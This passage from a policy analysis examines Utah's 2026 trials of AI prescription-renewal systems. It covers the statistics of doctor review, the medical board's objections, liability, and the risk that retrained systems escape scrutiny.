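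Those are better rules, but the sample is small. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review the first 100 patients in advance. A system that truly agreed with doctors 91% of the time would still have about a 10% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If ten of the 100 patients should not have the drug and the system catches all ten, the result rules out only a miss rate above about 26%. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to start with acne creams, since most of their likely side effects are dryness and redness.

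### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had made it, and asked for a suspension in April. It argued that every renewal requires clinical judgment, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect, and that patients could stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) adds that a doctor may discover that a condition is getting worse when a patient requests a refill.

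The state declined to suspend the trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal in the first stage. This answers the worry about patients in April, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stages, when most renewals will reach the pharmacy before a doctor has seen them.

Doctronic has a better reply in its application, which says that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so a system that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than current practice. Patients who run out of medicine also come to harm. Doctronic could well be right, but its system's agreement with reviewing doctors can't establish that. The state would need to compare these patients' outcomes with those of similar patients whose own doctors renew their prescriptions.

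Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher quoted by TechTarget, criticises the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. The contract lets injured patients sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system. But it also protects doctors from state discipline if their only role is to be the named prescriber on renewals that the system authorised. The named doctor may then have little reason to check the prescription, which removes one of the main reasons to trust the forecast about a human doctor.

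By November 2026 Utah had kept the Doctronic trial but removed two drugs from its list, and had changed how it set up later trials. Nolla met the licensing board before its trial began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new trials also have outside evaluators. These changes address the complaint that a company was evaluating its own system.

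Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a system after a regulator has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the first version received. Doctronic can't add services without the state's written approval, but it promised in its application to feed clinical outcomes back into the system's training. The review stages are based on patient counts, so a retrained system could move to lighter supervision based on cases that an earlier version handled. Utah could prevent this by sending each significantly changed version back to the first stage, or by agreeing in advance on the tests that a new version must pass, as the FDA does with device makers.
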